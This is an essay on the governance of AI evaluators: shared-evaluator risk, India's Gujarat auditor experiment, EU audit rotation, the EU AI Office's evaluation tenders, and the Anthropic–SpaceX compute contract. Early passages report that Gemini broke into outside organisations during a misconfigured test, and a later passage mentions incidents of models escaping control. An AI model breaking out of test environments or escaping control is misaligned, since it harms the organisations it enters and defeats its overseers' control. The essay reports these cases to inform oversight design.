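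Others see a danger in the dependence itself. Bhimireddy observed that the large developers rely on a small number of specialist firms for testing and other work. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers depend heavily on evaluator infrastructure they often can't control. In this case, a failure at a company with about 50 employees affected four competitors.

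A shared error in measurement would be harder to detect than a break-in. If a fault in Irregular's scoring made every model look less capable of hacking than it was, four companies might release models with too few safeguards, and there would be no hacked organisation to alert them to the mistake. There is no evidence that this happened. But a customer that saw only its own results could easily miss such a fault, and because the contracts are secret, it is hard for a customer to know how many of its rivals use the same tests. Having each company manage its suppliers separately is poorly suited to this risk, so the systemic concern is justified even though the 2026 failure was ordinary.

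Dividing the work among more evaluators would limit the damage from any one error and give customers alternatives. But it would also create more test environments that someone could misconfigure, and spread a small pool of specialists more thinly. A cheaper precaution would be to have a second evaluator repeat a sample of Irregular's tests in its own environment, which might expose a scoring fault.

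Sharing an evaluator also had one clear benefit. OpenAI learned of its incident two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Meta and Google heard at about the same time. If each company had used a different contractor, Anthropic's public post might still have prompted the others to search their records, as METR did. But Google had not reported Gemini's break-ins in the two months since May, and without Irregular's warning, Google and the companies that Gemini entered might never have found out about them.

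Whether Irregular had any contractual duty to pass on the warning is not public. The SC Media commentary proposes three terms that would make such warnings more dependable:

- The evaluator must notify a customer of a serious fault in any environment that the customer's tests used, even if the fault came to light during another customer's test.
- The customer can require the evaluator to check which of its past tests used the faulty configuration.
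- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every test, including the version of the environment and its network settings.

Such records would have helped Anthropic, which had to search transcripts for signs of internet access and missed the January incident on its first attempt. With an accurate record of the network settings for every run, Irregular could have given Anthropic a list of the runs that had internet access. Confidentiality is not a serious obstacle, because the evaluator can provide this information without naming its other customers. The commentary adds that smaller customers would gain most, because large AI companies can often get answers through their close relationships with evaluators.

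## When someone else chooses or rotates the auditor

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each chose Irregular to test their models, and METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. A company that picks its own evaluator can favour a lenient one without having to dismiss a strict one. Governments have tried to prevent this in other industries by taking the choice of auditor away from the company or by making it change auditor after a fixed number of years. The best evidence on taking away the choice comes from polluting factories in India, and the most experience with mandatory rotation comes from financial auditing in Europe.

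### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

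The existing system had strict formal rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But many auditors seemed to be skipping the measurements, judging by their prices. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

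The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
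- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

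Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at plants that had kept their own auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, these auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings, which suggests that the auditors made up many of their numbers. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

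The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but the assigned auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, on plants slightly over the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

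The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the difference in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

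### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system received all the changes at once. With only 473 plants, the sample was too small to test each change separately and get meaningful results. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer replace them, because they feared the back-checks, or because they had a better-paid job to lose.

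Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency attracts business. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system. Nor did it come simply from auditors having more money, since they could have spent that money on better work at every plant.

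The evidence that incentive pay helped is weaker. Reported pollution at the assigned plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This comparison was not randomised, so it assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the start of the second year.

A reform that copied only one part for AI might therefore achieve little. If developers paid into a common fund for evaluations but still chose who received the money, an evaluator would have the same reason to please the developer, because the developer could choose a different evaluator next time.

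### Compulsory rotation of financial auditors in Europe

Gujarat's old rules made plants change auditors after three years, but false reports were still common. An auditor that must leave one plant still wants other plants to hire it. Rotation limits how long a company can keep a lenient auditor, but the company can then find another lenient one.

After the 2008 crisis, the European Union made rotation compulsory for financial audits of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The main rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, has been in force since June 2016. A company must appoint its audit firm for at least one year and may not keep it for more than ten, though a member state can set a shorter maximum.

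According to the text in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, member states can also extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if it appoints more than one firm to audit it jointly. A firm that reaches the limit must then wait four years before auditing the company again. CEAOB, the committee of European audit supervisors, recommends that a shorter break should not reset the limit, so that a company can't avoid it by briefly hiring another firm.

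Countries have used these options differently. Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the profession, counted 13 rotation regimes in 30 European countries. In countries that allow the extension after a tender, an incumbent that wins one tender can stay for two decades, which is closer to re-selection than to rotation.

Rotation changes an auditor's incentives most at the end of its term. In the earlier invented example, an unwelcome finding cost the evaluator an expected $800,000. In the last year before compulsory rotation, the same finding would cost almost nothing, because the client has almost no future business to offer. In the first year of a ten-year term, the auditor has nearly as much to lose as it would without the rule.

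The research gives little reason to think rotation improves audits. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, studied Spain, which once required companies to change audit firms after nine years. Auditors were no more willing to warn that a struggling company might fail while the rule was in force than after its repeal. But Spain repealed the rule in 1995, before it had forced many firms to rotate, so the study tests the effect of expecting rotation more than the effect of rotation itself.

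Italy has enforced rotation for much longer. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a rotation than later in the auditor's term. New auditors worked extra hours and charged less at first, then raised their fees. The lower early quality fits the common objection that a new auditor does not yet know where a company's problems are likely to be. Rotation could still be worthwhile overall, since an auditor who expects a successor to examine the books might stay honest in the later years.

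The United States considered compulsory rotation after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the country's securities regulator spoke in favour, but Congress did not adopt it. When the government's General Accounting Office surveyed the largest audit firms in 2003, nearly all expected the first year with a new client to cost over 20% more than later years. The firms stood to lose clients under rotation, but the Italian study also found that new auditors worked longer hours.

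Supporters of the European rules also hoped that smaller firms would win more of the work. Mazars (2017), an audit firm that stood to gain from this, thought any real effect on market concentration might take about ten years. It complained that companies were conservative about whom they invited to bid, and that a firm without an existing relationship rarely won. If companies only rotate among the same few large firms, each firm that loses a client because of the rule can expect to gain one from a rival, and none has much reason to become known as strict.

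### The European AI Office hires its own evaluators

The European AI Office has gone further than rotation by choosing and paying evaluators itself. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its 2025 tender split the work into six lots. Five covered risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over models, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks to society. The sixth was for software to test models that act as agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million.

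Divided evenly among six lots and three years, this modest budget comes to about €500,000 per lot per year, within the range Brundage and colleagues guess for one basic audit of one leading developer.

FAR.AI, a non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that its group had won the three-year lot on weapons. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the group has three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028, with the Dutch research organisation TNO and others. METR's contract with the Office covers methods for assessing loss of control.

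The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the official notice of the tender, shows how the Office divided the work:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Modelling risks and proposing thresholds | Contractors and the Office, in joint workshops |
| Building new tests | Contractors, for the Commission's private use |
| Carrying out complex evaluations, such as simulated attacks | Contractors, when the Office asks |
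| Following new models, incidents and methods | The Office, with regular briefings from contractors |
| Deciding whether a developer complies with the Act | The Office |
| Requesting safety measures or restricting a model | The Commission |

The Commission thus keeps the decisions with legal force, but policy and operations are less separate at the start of the process, when contractors help set the thresholds for dangerous ability. Those thresholds largely determine what a test result will mean. Technopolis had also helped the Office prepare the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act, though independent experts drafted the code. This overlap is hard to avoid when the contractors know more about the subject than the customer does. It is also less worrying than a developer writing its own test, because the contractors have no model to sell.

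The Office is trying to build its own expertise. The European Commission (2026) expects to recruit for about 40 contract posts at the Office during 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff, to strengthen enforcement. The Office can also consult a scientific panel, whose members serve renewable 24-month terms. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel in October 2026 to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control. Without in-house expertise, the Office would struggle to tell a poor evaluation from a good one, and its contractors would have less reason to fear losing the work.

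### How the Office can hold its contractors to account

The notice does not state how the Office would score bids, what it counts as a conflict of interest, or when it can dismiss a contractor. Similar purchases give some indication of the first two. For a contract to support the UK AI Security Institute, listed on the British procurement site Find a Tender, quality made up 70% of a bid's score, price 20% and social value 10%. Giving quality the most weight makes sense for evaluation, because a bidder with a low price may be planning to do less work.

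The closest comparison on conflicts of interest is another tender from the same European Commission department, *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025). Its bidders must declare that they have neither a conflict of interest nor a "professional conflicting interest", meaning other work that could affect how well they perform the contract. In AI safety, a strict reading of such a clause could exclude evaluators such as SecureBio and METR, which both work with Anthropic and may at some point help the AI Office judge Anthropic's models. Excluding them would deprive the Office of some of the most experienced evaluators available, so it is probably better to disclose the relationship and keep them off particular cases.

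Dismissal is less of a worry here than in a developer's contract, because a regulator generally wants to hear bad news. Re-selecting contractors should also be practical. The contracts last about three years, and the new tests are for the Commission's private use, so it should be able to give them to a successor. A new contractor would still lack the old one's experience of running them. Because the known end dates are close together, several contractors could be replaced at once, which could leave the Office short of expertise for months.

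The Office has an advantage that METR lacks at Anthropic, because a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer therefore cannot quietly end an inconvenient evaluation by withdrawing access.

But a government may have its own reasons to avoid bad news. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that even financially secure member states might hesitate to act against AI companies in which they were investing. He was referring to national regulators, but the AI Office could face similar pressure. It could avoid bad results without tampering with them by declining to order an evaluation. An independent evaluator that depends only on government contracts would have little power to object.

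### Licensing evaluators

A government can also license evaluators and let developers choose among them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialities. Their "auditor of auditors" would be modelled on the private non-profit board that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee financial audits. That board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI equivalent would set its own standards, subject to final government approval.

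Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, and careless ones would risk losing more than a single client. It would do less to prevent leniency. Every auditor in the Gujarat study already had a licence that the regulator could revoke, yet auditors routinely invented readings because hardly anyone checked them. A licensing body for AI would need the money and staff to repeat evaluations, and the right to see unreleased models. Otherwise it would judge evaluators mainly by their paperwork.

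The US government also buys evaluations directly. SecureBio won a contract for biological tests from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing, before it won the European one (SecureBio, 2026). As in Europe, the government chooses the evaluator instead of the developer, but only for the tests it buys.

### Would appointment and rotation work for AI?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organizations evaluate AI, and the same names recur. SecureBio works for the European and American governments and for Anthropic. SaferAI, its partner in Europe, also won a contract to review the UK AI Security Institute's methods for assessing risk. DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, awarded that contract without a competitive call, saying that technical reasons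 ruled out competition.

Excluding evaluators with ties to a developer would shrink the pool further. Suppose eight organisations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Two do paid work for its developer, one employs people who own the developer's shares, and three are busy. A random draw would then have two candidates, and the developer could easily guess which one would be chosen. Random assignment also doesn't remove financial ties, so somebody has to collect and check declarations of them before the draw.

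The Gujarat result that the same auditors behaved differently under different systems is encouraging, because AI evaluators would also alternate between working for governments and for developers. But an auditor in Gujarat could offend one plant and still find work at hundreds of others, while an AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen important developers to work with. If it writes a harsh report on Anthropic for the AI Office, Anthropic could give it less access in its private work. An appointing body could offset this by promising enough steady work that an evaluator didn't need the developer's goodwill, but that would cost far more than €9 million.

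Rotation suits the field poorly, at least for now, because an evaluator has to learn a developer's tools, models and internal records before it knows where to look. If that takes six months, it would use up half of a one-year term, a sixth of a three-year term or a twentieth of a ten-year term. But METR has been a separate organisation for only about three years, so a ten-year limit would not affect it until the 2030s. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must invest in learning about the client. As a compromise, the organisation could stay while the individuals leading its evaluations change every two or three years. It would keep its knowledge, but nobody would spend a decade with the same client.

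Back-checks are easier to copy than either. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. In one respect this would work better than it did in Gujarat, because a stored model stays the same between tests, while a plant's emissions might have changed between the two visits. But results also depend on a test's budget and methods, so the second evaluator would need the original settings as well as the model.

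Incentive pay would need more care for AI evaluators. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, which is reasonable when both measure the same smoke with the same equipment. An AI evaluator might differ from the checker because it found a dangerous ability that the checker missed. A bonus for agreement would penalise the evaluator for that discovery and push evaluators towards the same standard tests. A flat fee would be safer, with penalties only if an evaluator skipped agreed work or reported results that its own records contradict.

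## Anthropic and SpaceX: a compute contract either side can end in 90 days

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from SpaceX under agreements that, from early 2027, either company can end on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. The two companies do not need each other equally. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because in February 2026 it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

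### What the two companies agreed

The deal became public on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had built it to train Grok, but Grok had not used all its capacity, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was severely short of computing power after its usage and revenue had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026. Amazon and Google reportedly could not bring capacity online fast enough to meet the demand, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it had Colossus.

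SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, added that the agreements covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. At the full monthly rate, that is roughly $3,850 per chip, including storage and networking.

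The companies expanded the deal several times before October. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, put its spending on the deal at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The fee rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. In September, Reuters had reported a total of $84.5 billion, based on a confidential draft. Anthropic will owe the full $120.5 billion only if neither company uses its right to end the contract early. Anthropic has no such right in most of its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

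### Three years or 180 days?

SpaceX's first prospectus gave no minimum period. The passage that Willison (2026) quotes allowed either party to terminate on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. NDTV (2026) reported that he called the agreement a "180 day lease" with 90 days' notice on either side after that. The amended prospectus then gave an initial period of three months, after which either party could give 90 days' notice.

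| Account | First chance to give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | Immediately | 90 days after the start |
| Musk's post, late May | After 180 days, if taken literally | About nine months after the start |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June | After three months | About six months after the start |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Between April and June 2027 |

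Musk and the amended prospectus probably describe the same terms. Three months plus 90 days' notice makes a six-month minimum, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* points out, and six months is about 180 days. Taken literally, though, Musk's words mean that neither side could give notice until day 180, so the minimum would be nine months. The extra three months would be worth $3.75 billion at the full fee. The prospectus is the better guide because SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for its contents.

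Six months at the full fee is $7.5 billion, a sixth of the total investors had seen about a week earlier. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* predicted that analysts would press SpaceX on that gap while the company was marketing its shares.

Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, and he repeated this on 1 June, according to *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026). SpaceX also told investors in its amended prospectus that it could reassign the capacity to its own projects, which fits that explanation. But Musk had a reason to present the deal this way, because a large customer that might leave after six months looks less alarming to investors if SpaceX wanted the short term. Anthropic has not publicly given its account. The short term may have suited it too, because it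 uses expensive short-term capacity to cover shortages until cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

Under the terms in Anthropic's October prospectus, neither company can yet give notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that notice on the first possible day would end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Infobae estimates the end of April and the end of June, assuming that the initial periods run to the end of the month. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from December 2026 to June 2027, the total would be $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the ceiling.

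On 11 November an account on X posted what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. The summary suggested that the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. As of 17 November, Infobae had found no report of a cancellation notice.

### Could Anthropic replace the capacity in 90 days?

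SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as an industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data centre online, and Colossus 1 alone supplies more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX brought the first cluster of chips at Colossus 1 online in 122 days by converting an old factory, and the first cluster at Colossus II in 91 days. Even SpaceX's fastest time is a day longer than the notice period, and it covers only part of a site. Musk has since given slower figures of eight or nine months for SpaceX and two and a half years for its competitors, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*.

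If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic could turn to the large amount of capacity it has already ordered elsewhere. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. But Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX could give notice from January, while Anthropic expects to make nearly all the payments on its conditional orders after September 2027. Some firm orders will arrive earlier, so the shortfall would be partial, but it could last for months.

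Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 gives a rough estimate of what it would lose if the contract ended. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that it said cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Anthropic did not name the supplier. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the two sums nearly match but did not treat them as the same money. If they are the same, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing but would have supplied less than half of the capacity, because its chips cost more.

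Losing even a third of its capacity in April would force Anthropic to choose between serving customers and training new models. It could lower the usage limits it raised in May, but some customers would then switch to competitors, including Grok. SpaceX is a sole-source operator, as defined earlier, for any capacity that Anthropic must replace within 90 days. That may change in late 2027 if Anthropic's other suppliers deliver on time.

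A longer notice period would help Anthropic only if it applied to SpaceX. If both sides had to give a year's notice, Anthropic would have time to find a replacement, but it would also owe $37.2 billion after deciding to leave, instead of about $9.3 billion under the present terms. A customer does best when it can leave in 90 days but the operator must give a year's notice. SpaceX had little reason to offer that in May, when Anthropic badly needed chips.

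### Cancelling in order to raise the price

On a podcast released on 8 November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could use its right to cancel to raise the price. If data centres became scarcer, it could give Anthropic notice and then offer the contract back at two to three times the price. Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Palihapitiya expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax incentives and slow construction. Teslarati adds that the incoming governor of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium on approving new data centres.

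The sums would be very large:

| | Monthly fee | Fee for a year | Increase over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present price | $3.1 billion | $37.2 billion | None |
| Doubled | $6.2 billion | $74.4 billion | $37.2 billion |
| Tripled | $9.3 billion | $111.6 billion | $74.4 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, which is less than the doubled fee. But its revenue is growing quickly, and it had $131.7 billion in available funds before it raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November. It could survive a year at double the price, though at great expense.

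Whether it should pay depends on how likely SpaceX is to carry out the threat. Let F be the present monthly fee, N the new fee that SpaceX demands, V the monthly value of the capacity to Anthropic before it pays any fee, and q the chance that SpaceX really would leave if Anthropic refused. If Anthropic has no replacement, and the alternative to leaving is that SpaceX keeps the old price, then refusing is the better choice when

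q < (N − F) / (V − F)

The fees in this example are real, but the other figures are hypothetical. Suppose the capacity is worth $8 billion a month to Anthropic, and SpaceX demands double the present fee. The right-hand side is then 3.1 divided by 4.9, or 63%, so Anthropic should refuse unless it thinks SpaceX is at least 63% likely to carry out its threat. A customer that needs the service more should give in to a less convincing threat. If the capacity is worth $15 billion a month, the threshold falls to 26%, and Anthropic should pay at or above that level, even if it thinks SpaceX is probably bluffing.

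Whether SpaceX's threat to end the contract is credible depends on what another tenant would pay for the chips. If the best alternative is $2.5 billion a month, SpaceX would lose $600 million a month by carrying out the threat, plus the rent for any time the chips stood idle. If another tenant would pay $4 billion, the threat is credible, but SpaceX would still gain by accepting any offer from Anthropic above $4 billion, so its demand for $6.2 billion is partly a bluff. Anthropic's desperation alone is therefore not enough to raise the price two to three times, as Palihapitiya forecasts. Other tenants must also be willing to pay nearly that much, or Anthropic must believe that they are.

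Musk answered that the clause "works both ways". He said that if computing power became plentiful and cheap, SpaceX's revenue would fall, and there would be "no crying in the casino for either party". He is right about the contract's wording. Anthropic could make the same threat in reverse by giving notice and offering to stay at half the price.

But SpaceX gains most by leaving when chips are scarce and Anthropic cannot find others, while Anthropic gains most by leaving when chips are plentiful and SpaceX cannot find another tenant. An equal right to leave therefore helps whichever company has the stronger market position, which in late 2026 was SpaceX. If Anthropic left during a glut, SpaceX would lose revenue but keep the chips, which it could use for Grok. If SpaceX left during a shortage, Anthropic would lose chips it needs to serve its own customers.

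In May Musk wrote that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would give it a "reasonable off-ramp". In July he pledged never to cut off its computing power "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. He pointed out that SpaceX launches satellites for its competitors on fair terms. But he made these promises in social media posts, and SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its amended prospectus mentions no off-ramp beyond the 90 days. A large price rise would not break either promise, since Musk also wrote in June that the deal might continue at a higher price.

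SpaceX's reputation with other customers may restrain it more. Google and the AI developer Reflection AI rent compute from SpaceX under similar exit terms. If SpaceX doubled Anthropic's price by threatening to end the contract, those customers would expect the same treatment and look for other suppliers. This restraint is weakest in a severe shortage, when they would have few alternatives.

Anthropic could have asked for protection in the contract, and could still do so if the companies amend it again. A cap on price increases for the first year after a notice would remove most of the profit from cancelling and re-signing. A gradual handover, in which SpaceX took back a quarter of the chips every three months, would make Musk's "reasonable off-ramp" enforceable in court. SpaceX would presumably want a higher fee in return.

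### How much SpaceX depends on Anthropic

Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion and an operating profit of $431 million. If Customer B is Anthropic, it probably provided about two thirds of the division's revenue. Without those payments, and with the same costs, the division would have lost about $4.6 billion.

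*SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, a German market report, cites an estimate by Kutgun Maral, an analyst at Evercore ISI, for the first quarter of 2027, when the full fee should apply. Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion that quarter, which is 25% to 28% of the revenue SpaceX forecasts. Maral saw little short-term risk, because Anthropic is short of computing power and has plenty of money, but asked how much SpaceX relied on one tenant.

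SpaceX is also borrowing and spending heavily to expand. It invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter and forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Rises Overnight*. Musk said it had arranged another $40 billion of debt, mainly for chips due in the first half of 2027. Anthropic and Google will both gain the right to leave just as those chips arrive. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* notes that Google's contract is worth $920 million a month and that either party can end it on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. The two tenants now provide more than half of SpaceX's income, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can count on only $9.3 billion in rent from Anthropic, the amount due during a notice period. That is about a quarter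 of what SpaceX planned to invest in the last three months of 2026.

High prices weaken Anthropic's apparently strong position. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. At that rate, a tenant that leaves after a year has already covered the cost of the equipment, and any later rent is mostly profit. SpaceX would much rather keep such a tenant, but losing one would not ruin the company.

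Finding another tenant of the same size would be harder than these prices suggest. Few companies can pay $37 billion a year for computing power. Musk says lenders have almost stopped financing the smaller firms that rent out chips, so those firms are unlikely to take the capacity. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate, but Musk is suing its leaders. SpaceX could use some of the chips for Grok, though an analyst quoted by Roytburg estimated in May that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year. SpaceX might therefore have to split the capacity among several tenants at lower prices.

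Both companies thus have good reason to continue for now, and the October expansion suggests they know it. Anthropic looks more likely to leave once its own capacity is ready. Cape Fear Advisors assume Anthropic would give up SpaceX's chips first, because the contract is large and easy to end, and because Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply. The lending squeeze Musk describes could delay this, because Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer if its other suppliers cannot borrow enough to build.

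### The right to take back the computers if Claude "harms humanity"

Soon after the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their systems good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the full post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

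This right is probably not in the contract. Roytburg and Euronews (2026) noted that the press release did not mention it, and neither could confirm that it was in the agreement. SpaceX's summary in its amended prospectus covers the price, the right to terminate, the ownership of Anthropic's models and SpaceX's freedom to reassign the chips, but no condition about harm. A summary can omit terms, so the contract might still contain one. But investors would want to know about a right to cut off a customer that provides a third of revenue, so its absence from the summary suggests that the contract does not include it.

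From 2027 SpaceX will hardly need a separate right to reclaim the chips, because it can give 90 days' notice for any reason, whether because it thinks Claude harms humanity, because it wants the chips for Grok, or because Musk has changed his mind. Such a right would still let SpaceX act before January and March, when it can't yet give ordinary notice. It might also let SpaceX take the chips back at once instead of after 90 days, which would be far worse for Anthropic.

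Nobody has said who would decide that harm had occurred. Willison presumes that Musk would, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk. Gene Munster, an investor who put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80%, told Roytburg that the provision matters less than who is running it. Musk's opinions of Anthropic have changed quickly. In February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men. In May he spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and came away impressed. By July he was calling the company the leader in AI. If Musk decides what counts as harm, the clause could cover a dispute about Claude's political opinions as well as a cyberattack.

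Such a clause reverses the separation of policy from operations, because the operator would judge the customer's conduct. There is a reasonable case for allowing this. If a model were doing serious damage and its developer refused to act, the compute provider could switch off the machines, while an evaluator could publish a warning but not stop the model. The provider is also outside the company whose product it is judging. The US government is not a ready alternative. Anthropic has proposed a law that would let the government intervene in narrowly defined emergencies, IBTimes UK reports, but Congress has not passed it.

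Cutting the power at Colossus, however, would not necessarily stop Claude. Anthropic also runs the model on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and could move the harmful work there while making customers with less urgent work wait. If only one provider has the clause, it works mainly as a punishment. It would reliably stop a harmful model only if every large provider had such a clause and they acted together.

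SpaceX is also badly placed to judge Anthropic. None of the terms it has disclosed gives it a right to test Claude, so it would probably rely on the same public reports as everyone else. Finding against Anthropic would gain it chips and perhaps customers for Grok, and it would be most tempted to do so when chips were scarce. Its own record on harm is poor. Euronews reports that in early 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, leading to investigations on three continents.

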